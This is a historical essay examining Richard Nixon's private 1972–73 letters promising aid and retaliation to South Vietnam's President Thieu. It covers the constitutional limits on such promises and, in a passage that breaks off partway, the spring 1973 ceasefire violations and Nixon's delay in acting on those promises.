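# Nixon's private guarantees to South Vietnam and why they were not honoured, 1972–1975

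## The 1973 settlement and who could commit the United States

On 27 January 1973 the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the southern communists' Provisional Revolutionary Government signed the Paris Accords, which ended direct American combat in the Vietnam War. Vietnam had been divided since 1954 into a communist North, governed from Hanoi, and an anti-communist South, governed from Saigon, which relied on American money, equipment and air power. To win the consent of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, President Richard Nixon sent him private assurances between October 1972 and January 1973, in letters he did not show to Congress or the public. Nixon promised that American aid would continue and that the United States would retaliate with force if the North broke the agreement.

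American aid to South Vietnam shrank, and the United States never carried out the retaliation Nixon had promised against North Vietnam. Congress, which had not seen his letters, banned American combat in Indochina in 1973. Nixon resigned over Watergate in August 1974, leaving the promise to his successor, Gerald Ford. North Vietnam's army took Saigon on 30 April 1975, the same month Congress learned of the letters.

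Only a few people handled the negotiations. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's assistant for national security affairs, ran them for the United States, largely without the State Department. His North Vietnamese counterpart was Le Duc Tho, a member of the Politburo, the communist party's ruling committee. General Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, carried Nixon's letters and later his ultimatums to Saigon, where Ellsworth Bunker was the American ambassador. Thieu's private secretary, Hoàng Đức Nhã ("Nha" in American documents), assisted him and later published his own account.

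### The terms of the Paris Accords

Kissinger and Tho worked out the main terms in Paris between 8 and 11 October 1972, when Tho dropped Hanoi's long-standing demand that Thieu be removed as part of any settlement. Three more months of bargaining and an eleven-day bombing campaign followed, yet the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on the period calls the final text "remarkably similar" to the October draft.

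Under that draft, all sides would cease fire where they stood. Within 60 days, American and other foreign troops would leave South Vietnam and prisoners of war would come home. The United States kept to this timetable, withdrawing its troops by the end of March 1973, and 591 American prisoners returned, according to Milestone Documents' *Paris Peace Accords*. The draft set no deadline for North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South, estimated at 140,000 to 300,000. The two South Vietnamese parties, Thieu's government and the Provisional Revolutionary Government, had only to discuss reducing the forces on both sides.

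Under the settlement, neither side could bring in reinforcements, and each could replace weapons only piece for piece. This gave the Americans a reason to deliver equipment quickly. In *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Vietnam (Bunker)* (1972), Bunker reported to Kissinger that he had told Thieu on 28 October 1972 that a large shipment of planes, tanks, artillery and trucks should be complete by 20 November, so that the South would have "the largest possible base for replacement". The South would not depend on further American promises for equipment it already had, but Congress would have to fund fuel, ammunition and spare parts every year.

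The Paris Accords did not oblige any outside power to punish a breach. Joint commissions of the warring parties would investigate violations and refer disagreements to inspectors from Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland, who could act only by unanimous agreement. Kissinger acknowledged this weakness when he presented the draft to Thieu and his advisers in Saigon on 19 October. According to the American minutes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the communists had moved 100 tanks to the town of An Loc that year without American intelligence noticing, and he expected the inspectors to do no better. He said the agreement would last if Hanoi knew that "any violation will have drastic consequences". He also said the United States would keep aircraft in Thailand and ships offshore to "react violently" to a breach, and had told the North Vietnamese so.

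The ceasefire therefore depended on a threat to Hanoi and a matching promise to Saigon. Scholars of bargaining would ask whether either was a credible commitment, meaning one that others have reason to expect its maker to carry out. Even a sincere maker must still have the means, the motive and the legal authority to act when the time comes.

Kissinger's own briefing gave Thieu reason to doubt that the United States had the means to honour its guarantees. Speaking "frankly in this room", Kissinger conceded that the United States could do little more to North Vietnam than it was already doing. Budget requests from January would steadily reduce American strength in the region, including through the withdrawal of about 98 B-52 bombers, and he feared that the communists would see this and wait.

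### Why Thieu refused, and why his signature mattered

Thieu's side received the draft in English, and a Vietnamese text arrived four hours after the meeting ended. Hoàng, in *Striving for a Lasting Peace The Paris Accords and Aftermath*, recalls spending almost three hours on it and finding 65 problems, about a dozen of them deal breakers. He also writes that Saigon's only warnings of a nearly finished agreement were two last-minute tips, one from a document that troops had found on a dead North Vietnamese soldier and the other from a *Newsweek* journalist just back from Hanoi. Kissinger told the meeting that he had passed on every North Vietnamese proposal as it came in. Both men may be right, since Kissinger had cabled the substance of the October breakthrough to Bunker for Thieu but, by his own admission, was handing over the text for the first time.

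On 22 October Thieu told Kissinger that he could not accept the draft. He objected most to the presence of North Vietnamese troops, who would be well placed to resume the war once the Americans had left. He also objected to treating the Provisional Revolutionary Government as a formal party, because this implied that it was sovereign over the areas communist troops held. The draft proposed a National Council of National Reconciliation and Concord, made up of communists, neutrals and members of his own government, to organise elections. Thieu considered it a coalition government in disguise. Smaller points in the draft added to his government's suspicion. Hoàng noticed that it referred to three countries in Indochina, whereas Saigon counted four, and that it never mentioned the demilitarised zone between North and South. His memoir appeared decades later and makes him look far-sighted, but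 a newspaper report from the end of October supports his account of the main issues. Papers Past's *No signing of peace pact today likely* reports that South Vietnam's foreign minister named the northern troops and the council as the matters still to settle.

Kissinger could fairly answer Thieu's objection to the council, because it could act only by unanimity and Thieu could therefore veto anything it tried to do, including holding elections. But he could point to nothing in the agreement that answered Thieu's objection to North Vietnamese troops staying in the South. He and Nixon instead privately assured Thieu that the United States would use massive airpower against violations that threatened South Vietnam's survival. The Office of the Historian calls these assurances "unequivocal commitments".

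Loyalty to Thieu, or at least the appearance of it, was part of the reason the United States did not sign without him. Nixon thought Thieu the only man capable of leading South Vietnam, and Kissinger wanted to show that the United States had not sacrificed an ally. But most of what Kissinger said on 19 October was about Congress. A few weeks earlier, the Senate had come within two votes of cutting off support for the war in exchange for the prisoners alone. The administration had spent an extra $4.1 billion on meeting that year's communist offensive, by methods Kissinger described as "at the very margin of legality", and would have to account for the money in January. If Hanoi published its terms and Thieu appeared to be the only obstacle to peace, Congress might end American involvement on whatever terms were available. Thieu knew how much his signature mattered. Papers Past's *Thieu in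 high spirits* reported that Saigon radio had announced that any agreement without it would be worthless.

Kissinger also argued, less convincingly, that if Thieu himself made peace and the North then broke it, the president would be in a stronger position at home to resume the bombing than if the war had dragged on. This assumed that Congress, which had nearly ended the war that autumn, would accept a return to the fighting once the troops and prisoners were home. The minutes don't show him offering any evidence for this, and Congress voted the other way in 1973.

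Nixon tried at first to accommodate Thieu and sent Kissinger back to Paris with 69 changes. Hanoi reopened points of its own, the talks broke down in December, and on the 18th Nixon began bombing the Hanoi and Haiphong area. The next day Haig told Thieu in Saigon that the United States would settle without him if necessary. Thieu replied that he was signing "not a treaty for peace but a treaty for continued U.S. support". The Office of the Historian's *Settlement Accomplished*, citing Haig's memoirs, records that Haig agreed.

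In October Kissinger had assured Thieu's advisers that he had not come to impose an agreement. By the second week of January he was advising Nixon to tell Thieu "flatly that you will proceed, with or without him", and Nixon wanted the text put to Thieu on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Nixon also had Kissinger recruit two senators friendly to South Vietnam, Barry Goldwater and John Stennis, to publicly urge Thieu to accept. Meanwhile, Kissinger insisted that nobody in the Cabinet, the bureaucracy or Congress get the slightest hint of how the talks stood. Congress therefore had no part in deciding what the United States would promise Thieu, although two of its members were enlisted to help persuade him.

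Thieu gave way a few days before the signing. The negotiators prepared two versions of the Paris Accords, one for two signatories and one for four, so that he would not have to recognise the Provisional Revolutionary Government. The versions differed only in the preamble and the signing paragraphs. Hoàng writes that Saigon signed because it had assurances of further aid and of a full-force American response if Hanoi violated the agreement.

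### What a president can promise alone

The American Constitution names one procedure for making a solemn international promise, the treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Nixon did not submit the Paris Accords to the Senate. Congress can also commit the country by statute, an ordinary law that both houses pass. To spend money, the government needs a separate statute, called an appropriation, that permits a given sum for a given purpose. Congress generally appropriates money one year at a time, so a promise of aid over many years depends on future votes.

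Presidents have nevertheless made most of their international agreements without a treaty vote, as executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that the State Department lists three sources of authority for them: a treaty already in force, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. Disputes arise mostly over agreements that rest on Article II alone.

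Nixon's Justice Department had set out its view of those powers in May 1972, five months before Kissinger flew to Saigon, in a statement by Assistant Attorney General Ralph Erickson to a Senate subcommittee. The statement is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Executive Agreements (1)*. Erickson argued that a president acting alone may recognise foreign governments, settle financial claims against them and, as commander in chief, make operational arrangements such as ceasefires. He was opposing a bill that would have let Congress reject executive agreements, so he had reason to define the president's powers broadly.

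Yet the precedent he relied on contains a limit. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt wanted to trade American destroyers for British naval bases without asking the Senate, and Attorney General Robert Jackson approved because the exchange would be complete on delivery and promised nothing for the future. When an arrangement carried "an obligation to exercise powers vested in the Congress", Jackson wrote, presidents customarily took it to the Senate first. Erickson also quoted the legal scholar Quincy Wright, who turned this into a test of whether an agreement imposes obligations that the president has no independent power to fulfil. If it does, the president should get a treaty or an authorising law before finally approving it.

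Nixon's promise of aid clearly fails that test, since only Congress could supply the money. His promise of retaliation is harder to judge. Nixon had just bombed the North on his own orders, and he could truthfully tell Thieu what he meant to do with forces that Congress had already paid for. He could not guarantee that Congress would keep paying for them, or that the next president would give the same order. How much more a president could promise in military matters was openly disputed. In June 1969 the Senate had resolved that a promise to help a foreign government with American troops or money required a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. The resolution had no legal force, and Erickson told the senators in 1972 that the question had no simple answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the courts have done little to settle it since.

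Congress did settle the narrower question of whether it had a right to know about executive agreements. By the early 1970s members were complaining that presidents used these agreements to avoid the Senate, sometimes without telling Congress they existed. Congress responded with the Case Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-403* (1972), which took effect on 22 August 1972, two months before Thieu saw the draft. It required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of "any international agreement, other than a treaty," as soon as practicable and no later than sixty days after it entered into force. If the president believed that immediate publication would harm national security, the text would go only to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, "under an appropriate injunction of secrecy" that only the president could lift.

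Secrecy was thus no excuse for withholding an agreement from Congress altogether. But the act gave Congress no power to reject what it received, set no penalty for failing to report an agreement and did not define "international agreement". The Congressional Research Service takes the phrase "entered into force" to refer to legally binding commitments; Congress brought certain non-binding ones under the act only decades later. The secretary of state therefore had to send Congress copies of Nixon's letters within 60 days if they bound the United States. Nixon could lawfully keep them secret if they only described what he intended to do, but in that case Thieu had signed the Paris Accords relying only on Nixon's intentions.

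## The letters of October 1972 to January 1973

Between October 1972 and January 1973 Nixon sent Thieu at least twelve letters. He began by offering aid. In November, when he could not get North Vietnam to agree in writing to leave the South, he promised to retaliate if it broke the peace agreement. By January he was repeating that promise while threatening to end all American aid unless Thieu signed. Kissinger, Haig or Bunker usually delivered the letters by hand and elaborated on them in conversation.

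The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds White House copies of six of the 1972 letters in a file titled *Vietnam*. Kissinger cabled the letters of 17 and 20 January 1973 to Bunker for delivery. Each was sent as a *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which bypassed the State Department. Kissinger later quoted the main threat of the 14 January letter in his memoirs, which *Time* excerpted under the title *White House Years*.

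| Date of letter | What Nixon promised | What he asked of Thieu | What he warned or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | "The fullest support", economic and military; "serious consequences" if Hanoi broke faith | Accept the draft | No explicit threat |
| 29 October | Support for strict enforcement; a meeting soon after the signing | Stop attacking the draft in public | Congress would cut off funds |
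| 8 November | "Firm guarantees", which he said he had already given; some changes to the draft | Say whether he would join | "Alternative courses of action" |
| 14 November | "Swift and severe retaliatory action" | Agree before the next round of talks | "Other alternatives" |
| 18 November | An effort to win Saigon's latest changes | Accept that some would fail | Loss of American public support |
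| 17 December | Bombing as a sample of his response to violations | Give a final answer to Haig | A settlement serving "U.S. interests alone" |
| 5 January | Continued aid; a response "with full force" | Join the settlement | The "gravest consequence" |
| 14 January | Assurances that Haig explained in person | Join the settlement | Public blame and an "immediate termination" of aid |
| 17 January | Recognition of Thieu's government; the United States "will react vigorously" | Answer by 20 January | "A total cutoff of funds" |
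| 20 January | "Strong mutual support"; a note on northern troops | Answer by noon on 21 January | Initialling without him |

### October and November: from aid to retaliation

Kissinger carried Nixon's letter of 16 October to Saigon along with the draft agreement. The letter was fairly precise about aid, which would include economic help and whatever military assistance the ceasefire terms allowed, but vague about enforcement. Nixon wrote that a breach by Hanoi would have "the most serious consequences", but not that the United States would impose them. He also told Thieu that the negotiators had obtained private assurances meant to address South Vietnam's security concerns, and that Washington considered these an essential part of the agreement. Thieu therefore had to trust Hanoi's unpublished promises to Washington as well as Washington's promises to him.

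Kissinger had been blunter in person on 19 October, when he talked of reacting "violently" to a breach. Hanoi broadcast the terms on 26 October, Kissinger answered with a press conference, and Saigon sent Washington a memorandum complaining about both. Nixon replied on 29 October, referring to Kissinger, that there would never be "any distinction between his views and mine". Thieu could reasonably take this to mean that Kissinger's spoken promises were the president's.

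In the same letter, Nixon wrote that Kissinger had been trying to keep Thieu from looking like the obstacle to peace, since looking that way would lead to an "inevitable cutoff by Congress of U.S. funds". He added that disunity between the two governments would "strip me of the ability" to maintain the support South Vietnam would need. Nixon had thus warned Thieu in writing, three months before Thieu signed, that he did not fully control the support he was offering.

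Nixon won re-election on 7 November and wrote to Thieu again the next day, complaining of Saigon's "distortions" and listing the changes he would seek from Hanoi. He would press for the unannounced withdrawal of some northern divisions and for both sides to demobilise soldiers one for one. He also claimed to have "repeatedly given firm guarantees" against violations. Neither October letter contained a direct promise to retaliate, so he was presumably counting what Kissinger and Bunker had told Thieu. Haig delivered the letter in Saigon on 10 November, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972*.

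Nixon also pointed to the "massive" resupply already under way, code-named Enhance Plus, which Bunker had described to Thieu in October. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird sent Nixon a report on it in mid-November, listing the aircraft, the army equipment and the ships carrying it. Like Roosevelt's destroyers of 1940, the deliveries were stronger evidence of American support than anything in the letters, because no later Congress could take them back. But they could not show what Nixon would do after a violation, and they let him argue that South Vietnam could now look after itself. Bunker made almost exactly that argument at the end of November. In a message printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those weeks, he told Kissinger that the Vietnamese had received the resources to do the job and that "we have discharged fully our responsibilities".

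Haig returned from Saigon and reported that the North Vietnamese troops were now Thieu's main worry. On 14 November Nixon admitted that he could not get Thieu the "absolute assurances" he wanted on this in the text of the agreement. Having failed to win them from Hanoi, he offered to retaliate instead, which was his first explicit written promise of force. He argued that the wording of the agreement mattered far less than what the two allies did if the enemy attacked again, and he played down the international inspectors for the same reason.

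Nixon and Kissinger chose the words with some care. The Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log* of their mid-November telephone call lists the wording, tone and "nuances" of a letter to Thieu, and the use of the word "unalterable". This was almost certainly the letter of 14 November, in which Nixon wrote of his "unalterable determination" to proceed.

By 18 November Saigon had sent another set of changes. Nixon agreed to try for them but was "not prepared to scuttle the agreement". He refused to press for any explicit mention of northern troops, partly because Hanoi would never accept it and partly because naming the troops might legitimise those who stayed. He made no new promise about violations.

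Six days later, in Paris, Kissinger read a harsher letter from Nixon aloud to Thieu's diplomats and gave a copy to Nguyen Phu Duc, Thieu's special assistant. Hoàng told Thieu about the letter the next morning. The Office of the Historian quotes an American memorandum of their conversation, so Washington had some way of learning what the two men said in private. Quoting Duc's message, Hoàng told Thieu that the allies would "go forward together" or "go our separate ways", and that Nixon was threatening to withdraw all American troops and cut off aid. The American analyst who commented on the conversation thought Thieu was calm but at a loss, and noted that Hoàng did most of the talking.

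Kissinger wanted to keep up the pressure when Duc came to Washington. According to the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Kissinger said that the president "must be brutal to Duc". Pham Dang Lam, who led Saigon's delegation in Paris, told Ambassador William Porter that assurances about the future relationship would help Saigon save face, because his government had long told its people that there could be no peace while northern troops remained. But promises that Thieu had to keep secret could do little to help his government save face at home.

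The Office of the Historian has transcribed notes that Nixon scribbled on a memorandum from Kissinger at about this time, probably in preparation for meeting Duc. He wrote "If not settled—aid is cut", and then that he needed support "for aid" and "for massive retaliation". The notes are useful evidence about the letters because they show that the dependence on American opinion was part of Nixon's own thinking about retaliation, as well as something he told Thieu to get a signature. They also show that the retaliation he had in mind was very large, at least as a talking point.

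### The December bombing as a demonstration

Thieu did not yield. According to the record published by the Office of the Historian, he said at a briefing in early December that he had kept his promise to take over the ground war in 1972 and that Nixon should now keep his to maintain air, logistical and financial support. He planned to have South Vietnam's National Assembly send a message to the American Congress asking for continued aid. This suggests that he understood that Congress controlled the money, although he still treated it as a body to petition and had no way to tell it what Nixon had promised. On 12 December he spoke to the Assembly for an hour. Haig told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Haig)* that Thieu had repeated his main objections of October.

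By then the talks with Hanoi were failing too, and Nixon sent Haig to Saigon with a letter dated 17 December, the day before the bombing began. Nixon wrote in *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu* (1972) that he wanted the attack to end the war quickly and to show how he would respond if North Vietnam violated the agreement.

Nixon was anxious that Thieu should not take the bombing to mean that the United States would fight on even if Hanoi met American terms. He told Thieu that Haig was "not coming to Saigon for the purpose of negotiating" and called the letter an "absolutely final offer". If Thieu refused it, Nixon would seek a settlement that served American interests alone. The Office of the Historian concludes that Nixon also meant the bombing to remind Saigon that American protection depended on its support for the agreement.

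The bombing partly supported Nixon's guarantees, since it showed that he would order B-52s against the North's main cities despite considerable political damage to himself. But he was bombing to get an agreement, while American prisoners were still in Hanoi and American troops were still in the South. A president enforcing the agreement a year or two later could not use either reason to justify bombing to the public. Nixon also wanted results before the new, more antiwar Congress convened in January. Because he chose a moment when he could act without Congress, the bombing gave Thieu almost no evidence of whether Nixon could act if Congress opposed him.

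The bombing changed little in the October draft. John Negroponte, then one of Kissinger's aides, remarked that "we are bombing them to force them to accept our concessions". Northern troops remained in South Vietnam even after what was likely to be the heaviest use of American power Thieu would see.

### January: the promise and the ultimatum

In *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (1973), dated 5 January, Nixon told Thieu that he would raise the issue of northern troops with Hanoi again, but that Hanoi was certain to refuse. He then made his most sweeping promise and set its condition in the same sentence. If Thieu decided "to go with us", the United States would continue aid after the settlement and "respond with full force" if North Vietnam violated it. Nixon also wrote that Congress's behaviour since its return had borne out his warnings.

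A week later, with the text complete, Nixon sent Haig back with the letter of 14 January. According to Kissinger's memoirs, Nixon told him that "Brutality is nothing" and promised worse if Thieu did not go along. In the passage that *Time* printed, Nixon wrote that he would initial the agreement alone if necessary and explain publicly that Thieu's government "obstructs peace". He warned that the result would be "an inevitable and immediate termination of U.S. economic and military assistance".

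Haig and Bunker met Thieu and Hoàng for two and three-quarter hours on 16 January. In *Backchannel Message From the Vice Chief of Staff of the Army (Haig)*, Haig reported to Kissinger that he had listed the assurances Nixon was ready to give. He had also told Thieu that restored unity would let Nixon continue aid and "react violently in case of violations". Haig warned that if Thieu refused, Congress would cut off aid and Nixon would feel compelled to "take the lead" in doing so.

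In the autumn letters, Nixon had described an aid cutoff as something Congress would impose and he was trying to prevent. Haig now told Thieu that Nixon would help bring it about. This change affects any judgment of how freely Thieu consented. It also weakened the message of friendship, since a president prepared to lead the campaign against aid in January might not fight hard for it later.

Haig also told Thieu that Nixon was in constant touch with congressional leaders, who unanimously expected a cutoff if the agreement failed. This is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's insistence that same month that nobody in Congress be given any hint of how the talks stood. Perhaps Nixon had discussed the mood in Congress without discussing the terms. Either way, Haig was citing the opinion of legislators who had not seen the promises he was delivering.

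Thieu objected again in writing on 17 January, and Nixon answered the same day. Kissinger told Bunker to deliver the reply without extensive discussion. Nixon listed thirteen improvements on the October draft, including one that would affect future aid by allowing the United States to replace equipment that South Vietnam had used up or lost, as well as what was damaged or worn out. He then restated his guarantees in a numbered list: the United States recognised Thieu's government as the only legitimate one in South Vietnam, did not recognise any right of foreign troops to remain there, and "will react vigorously to violations". Aid was not on the list, although the letter was largely about aid and the danger of losing it. Nixon said Vice President Spiro Agnew would come to Saigon to reaffirm the guarantees in public, and offered to do so himself at a meeting in California.

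When Bunker brought this letter on 18 January, Thieu wanted to know what Nixon would tell Americans in the television address planned for the 23rd. Kissinger sent Haig an outline to show Thieu, in another *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1973). In the address, Nixon would recognise Thieu's government, affirm "a continuing obligation" to supply it with necessary assistance, and ask Americans to stay vigilant. The outline contained no promise to retaliate. Kissinger left the full list of assurances for Agnew to repeat in Saigon and for Nixon to renew when he met Thieu around the beginning of March.

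The letter of 20 January gave Thieu the harshest warning about his dependence on Congress. Nixon wrote that even Goldwater and Stennis, who had carried South Vietnam's aid through the Senate for four years, were now saying that it could not continue if Saigon refused reasonable terms. He did not mention that he had asked Kissinger to recruit them to say this. The warning may still have been accurate, and two of Thieu's envoys had recently heard something similar. Kissinger had reported with satisfaction in *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that they had "gotten the right messages from Capitol Hill".

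Nixon told Thieu that he would meet congressional leaders on the evening of 21 January to inform them "in general terms of our course", and that he needed Thieu's answer before then. Without it, he said, he could not include the promised assurances in his speech, because they would no longer look like "a voluntary act on my part". Nixon wanted Americans to believe that he was offering the assurances freely, which was an odd reason to give an ally, since both men knew he was offering them in exchange for Thieu's signature. He did not propose to show the congressional leaders the letters or ask them to endorse his promises.

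This letter came with a draft note on the northern troops. Le Duc Tho had maintained throughout the talks that North Vietnam had no regular forces in the South, only southerners and volunteers under the Provisional Revolutionary Government. In the note, the United States quoted him at length and argued that if Hanoi said it had no army in South Vietnam, it could not claim a right to keep one there. Thieu could use this argument in public, but the note was a statement by the United States alone and did not require any soldiers to leave.

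Kissinger told Bunker that he could edit any sentence of the 20 January letter that struck him as "particularly offensive" before handing it over.

### What Nixon's words covered

On 14 November Nixon gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that, if Hanoi failed to abide by the terms, "it is my intention to take swift and severe retaliatory action". Taken strictly, this was an assurance about Nixon's intentions. He could sincerely intend to retaliate in November and lose the will or the power to do so by the following summer. Later in the same letter he wrote that the United States "will react very strongly and rapidly to any violation". This sentence says what the country would do and does not mention his intentions, yet he introduced it as a repetition of his "personal assurances".

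In January Nixon wrote "we" and "the U.S." where he had earlier written "I". "We will respond with full force" could refer to the administration or the nation, but "the U.S. will react vigorously" can only refer to the nation, and Nixon called this one of his "guarantees". The best argument that the letters bound the United States starts with that sentence, in which a president offered national action in return for a foreign leader's signature. The opposing argument starts with "my intention". The adjectives "absolute" and "firm" don't settle the matter, because they describe how strongly Nixon felt and not what authority he had.

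Nixon never defined a violation. Read literally, "any violation" would have included a single truckload of ammunition or a skirmish over a village, and both sides were likely to commit many of these. The Office of the Historian limits the commitment to violations that threatened South Vietnam's survival. Kissinger's account in *Time* is closer to this: Saigon would deal with guerrilla war and low-level violations, while the implicit threat of American retaliation deterred massive ones. If that was the real understanding, Thieu could not have learned it from the letters, and the two governments could easily disagree about whether to act on violations more serious than a skirmish but short of an invasion.

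The letters were equally vague about means. "Full force" did not rule out or specify any kind of military action. Airpower came up in conversation, and the December bombing was an example, but Nixon did not write that he would send B-52s or how long they would bomb. He also did not say how much aid he would provide.

Nixon set no end date either. He referred to "the post-settlement period" and, on 8 November, to working with Thieu "in my second term", which would have run until January 1977. He did not claim to speak for his successor. Thieu may not have thought this mattered much in the winter of 1972, when Nixon had just been re-elected and could expect to serve a full term.

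Most of the promises came with conditions of two kinds. Thieu could meet one himself by signing the peace agreement. The other was American support, and Nixon wrote on 14 November that to react effectively, "it is essential that I have public support". He treated the first as the way to secure the second, repeatedly telling Thieu that Congress and the public would stay behind him if Saigon stopped obstructing the peace. But a public relieved that the war was over might be even less willing to restart it. In his letters, Nixon neither warned Thieu of this nor showed any sign of having considered it. Thieu signed, but Congress banned further combat within months.

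### Why Thieu signed

Thieu described his choice to Haig on 16 January. "He could find no middle path," Haig reported. If he refused, the Americans would cut off aid, and he accepted that South Vietnam could not fight without it. If he agreed, South Vietnam would carry all the risks of a peace that left the northern troops in place. He also expected that refusing would lead to his removal or even his death. The fear was plausible, because army officers had overthrown and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 with American acquiescence.

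Haig wrote that Thieu eventually conceded he could handle the northern troops militarily and was worried mainly about the psychological effect on his people. Haig was reporting the success of his own arguments, so his account calls for some caution, but the concern was real enough. Thieu thought that whether the agreement held would depend on how Hanoi and his own people saw it, and the private assurances could not change either view.

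He spoke more openly to his National Security Council later that day. An American summary attached to Haig's cable records that he called the American proposals "lame". He told the council he could reject the agreement and resign as a "temporary hero", or act as a responsible leader. Asked whether he would meet Nixon before the signing, he said no, and that he would not meet him afterwards either until he had "some guarantees". By this he meant evidence that the United States would retaliate against the violations he expected. If it did, he would meet Nixon and thank him for keeping his promise, but if it did not, a meeting would embarrass him in front of his people.

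What Thieu told his council is the best contemporary evidence of doubt in Saigon. Hoàng, who had found so many faults in the October draft, was "silent and dejected" during Haig's visit. In his memoir he nonetheless credits the assurances with winning Saigon's signature. *The Palace File*, a later book by Nguyen Tien Hung, an adviser to Thieu, and the journalist Jerrold Schecter, centres on the letters. These accounts are compatible with what Thieu told his council if he could sign without believing Nixon. Nixon had done his best to make refusal as bad as possible for him. It seemed certain to end American aid and any prospect of American bombers, while signing preserved some chance of both, even if Thieu doubted the promise.

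Thieu also tried to make the promise harder to break. He told the council that he would rather have Nixon publicly call the North Vietnamese "foreign troops" than have an allusion to them in an agreement signed "only by the Secretary of State". Political scientists would say that he was seeking an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public statement, and he pursued it to the end. He gave way on 21 January, and at noon the next day Bunker brought him another letter from Nixon with a revised note on the northern troops. Bunker wrote that Thieu had "clearly crossed the bridge". He found him more cheerful than the night before and especially pleased that Nixon had offered "to state our views publicly" along the same lines as the note.

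Nixon had offered a statement on the status of the North Vietnamese troops. His promise to respond with full force remained in the letters. On 23 January he announced the settlement on television and told Americans that it had "the full support of President Thieu", according to the text in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *1.27.73*.

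## Spring 1973: the first violations and the question of Nixon's intent

Nixon soon had a chance to keep his promise. Within weeks of the ceasefire of 28 January 1973, North Vietnam was moving men and weapons south, and American intelligence was tracking the movement. Through March and April, Kissinger pressed for air strikes on the supply routes, but Nixon kept putting them off. These months are the best test of whether Nixon had meant what he wrote in his letters, because he was still president, Congress had not yet banned American bombing, and the Air Force still had planes in Thailand.

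### What each side did after the ceasefire

Kissinger visited Hanoi from 10 to 13 February. He offered the prospect of American economic aid if the peace held and warned of serious consequences if it failed. Afterwards he told Nixon that North Vietnam's leaders could either largely honour the agreement and rebuild their country, or use it "as an offensive weapon" and attack once the Americans had gone. If they chose to attack, he wrote in a report quoted in the State Department's *Attempting To Implement the Accords*, they would calculate that the United States lacked "the domestic base or will to respond". He thought they would ideally like to break the agreement and still collect the aid.

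The first violations began before the Americans had left. The estimates below come from the Department of Defense's official history, *No Peace in Indochina*; the State Department's historians; and the State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* for 28 March. Kissinger chaired the Washington Special Actions Group (WSAG), a committee of senior officials.

| Date in 1973 | Who made the estimate | What had moved south or was on its way |
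|---|---|---|
| End of February | James Schlesinger, director of central intelligence | 500 tanks; 1,250 trucks carrying ordnance and artillery |
| 28 March | CIA and military officials at the WSAG | 20,000 soldiers still on the trail; 4,000 tons of supplies on 24 March alone |
| 31 March | Elliot Richardson, defense secretary | 345 to 465 tanks; up to 200 artillery pieces; 15,000 soldiers, with 20,000 more on the way |
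| Mid-April | Department of Defense | 35,000 soldiers in South Vietnam or nearby sanctuaries |
| Mid-May | State Department | Over 300 tanks; about 300 artillery pieces; thousands of soldiers |
| End of the year | Department of Defense | More than 100,000 soldiers |

The tank estimates fell between February and May, which suggests they were rough. The diplomat William Sullivan told the WSAG that the Canadian inspectors had seen some of the evidence but felt unable to use it publicly, because it came from sensors and intercepted messages. At the same meeting, Schlesinger reported that the flow of soldiers appeared to be diminishing, although supplies were still moving heavily. Kissinger ordered that nobody say in public that infiltration was down.

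Much of this movement rebuilt an army that was already in the South. By one estimate, the communists had 219,000 troops there around the time of the ceasefire, after heavy losses in their 1972 offensive. George Carver of the CIA said the 20,000 men still on the trail would restore communist strength to the previous year's peak. The Paris Accords barred reinforcements, so this was still a breach. North Vietnam sent troops and weapons across the demilitarised zone and the Laotian border without inspection. It also set up two anti-aircraft missile sites at Khe Sanh, about 25 miles south of the zone.

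South Vietnam broke the ceasefire too. Both armies had rushed to seize territory before it took effect, in the "war of the flags", and both continued afterwards. The State Department's historians count hundreds of violations by both sides in the first few months. By late April the fighting had killed more than 6,600 South Vietnamese soldiers and driven over 200,000 people from their homes. Thieu's army retook land that communist forces had seized just after the signing, and in May Le Duc Tho proposed that it withdraw from everything it had retaken. By December Kissinger was telling Nixon that Saigon was the side gaining ground. Saigon had also been slow to help set up the controls on imported weapons. According to the State Department's minutes of 6 February, the WSAG had Bunker urge Saigon to name its legal ports of entry "without further delay".

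American officials did little to restrain South Vietnam. On 28 March Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that its army was about to begin operations in two regions. In response, Kissinger asked for a paper on what else Saigon might do militarily about the North's violations, and suggested that the South Vietnamese air force could attack the missiles at Khe Sanh.

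Hanoi's breaches were more dangerous because it was sending in an army that could later win the war. But both sides were fighting over villages, so Nixon would have struggled to present an American air strike as enforcing a peace that only Hanoi had broken.

### March: Kissinger recommends bombing and Nixon waits

On 5 March Kissinger told the WSAG that Nixon did not intend to let the North take the South by force, "particularly in 1973". By the next day Nixon was discussing air strikes. The Nixon Presidential Library's log of a taped conversation that day mentions a note to Hanoi, the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail (the North's supply route through Laos), and the assent of the Laotian premier, Souvanna Phouma. The library's logs list only the subjects of a conversation, so they rarely show what Nixon thought about them.

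Richardson sent Kissinger three options on 10 March: privately warn Hanoi, with an unspecified threat of further action; bomb the infiltration routes intensively for two or three days; or bomb and mine the North on the scale of the previous December. He expected the private warning to be the safest for the American prisoners still in Hanoi, but saw that even this would "virtually commit us to further action" if the North ignored it. He doubted that a few days of bombing would stop traffic that had continued through years of bombing.

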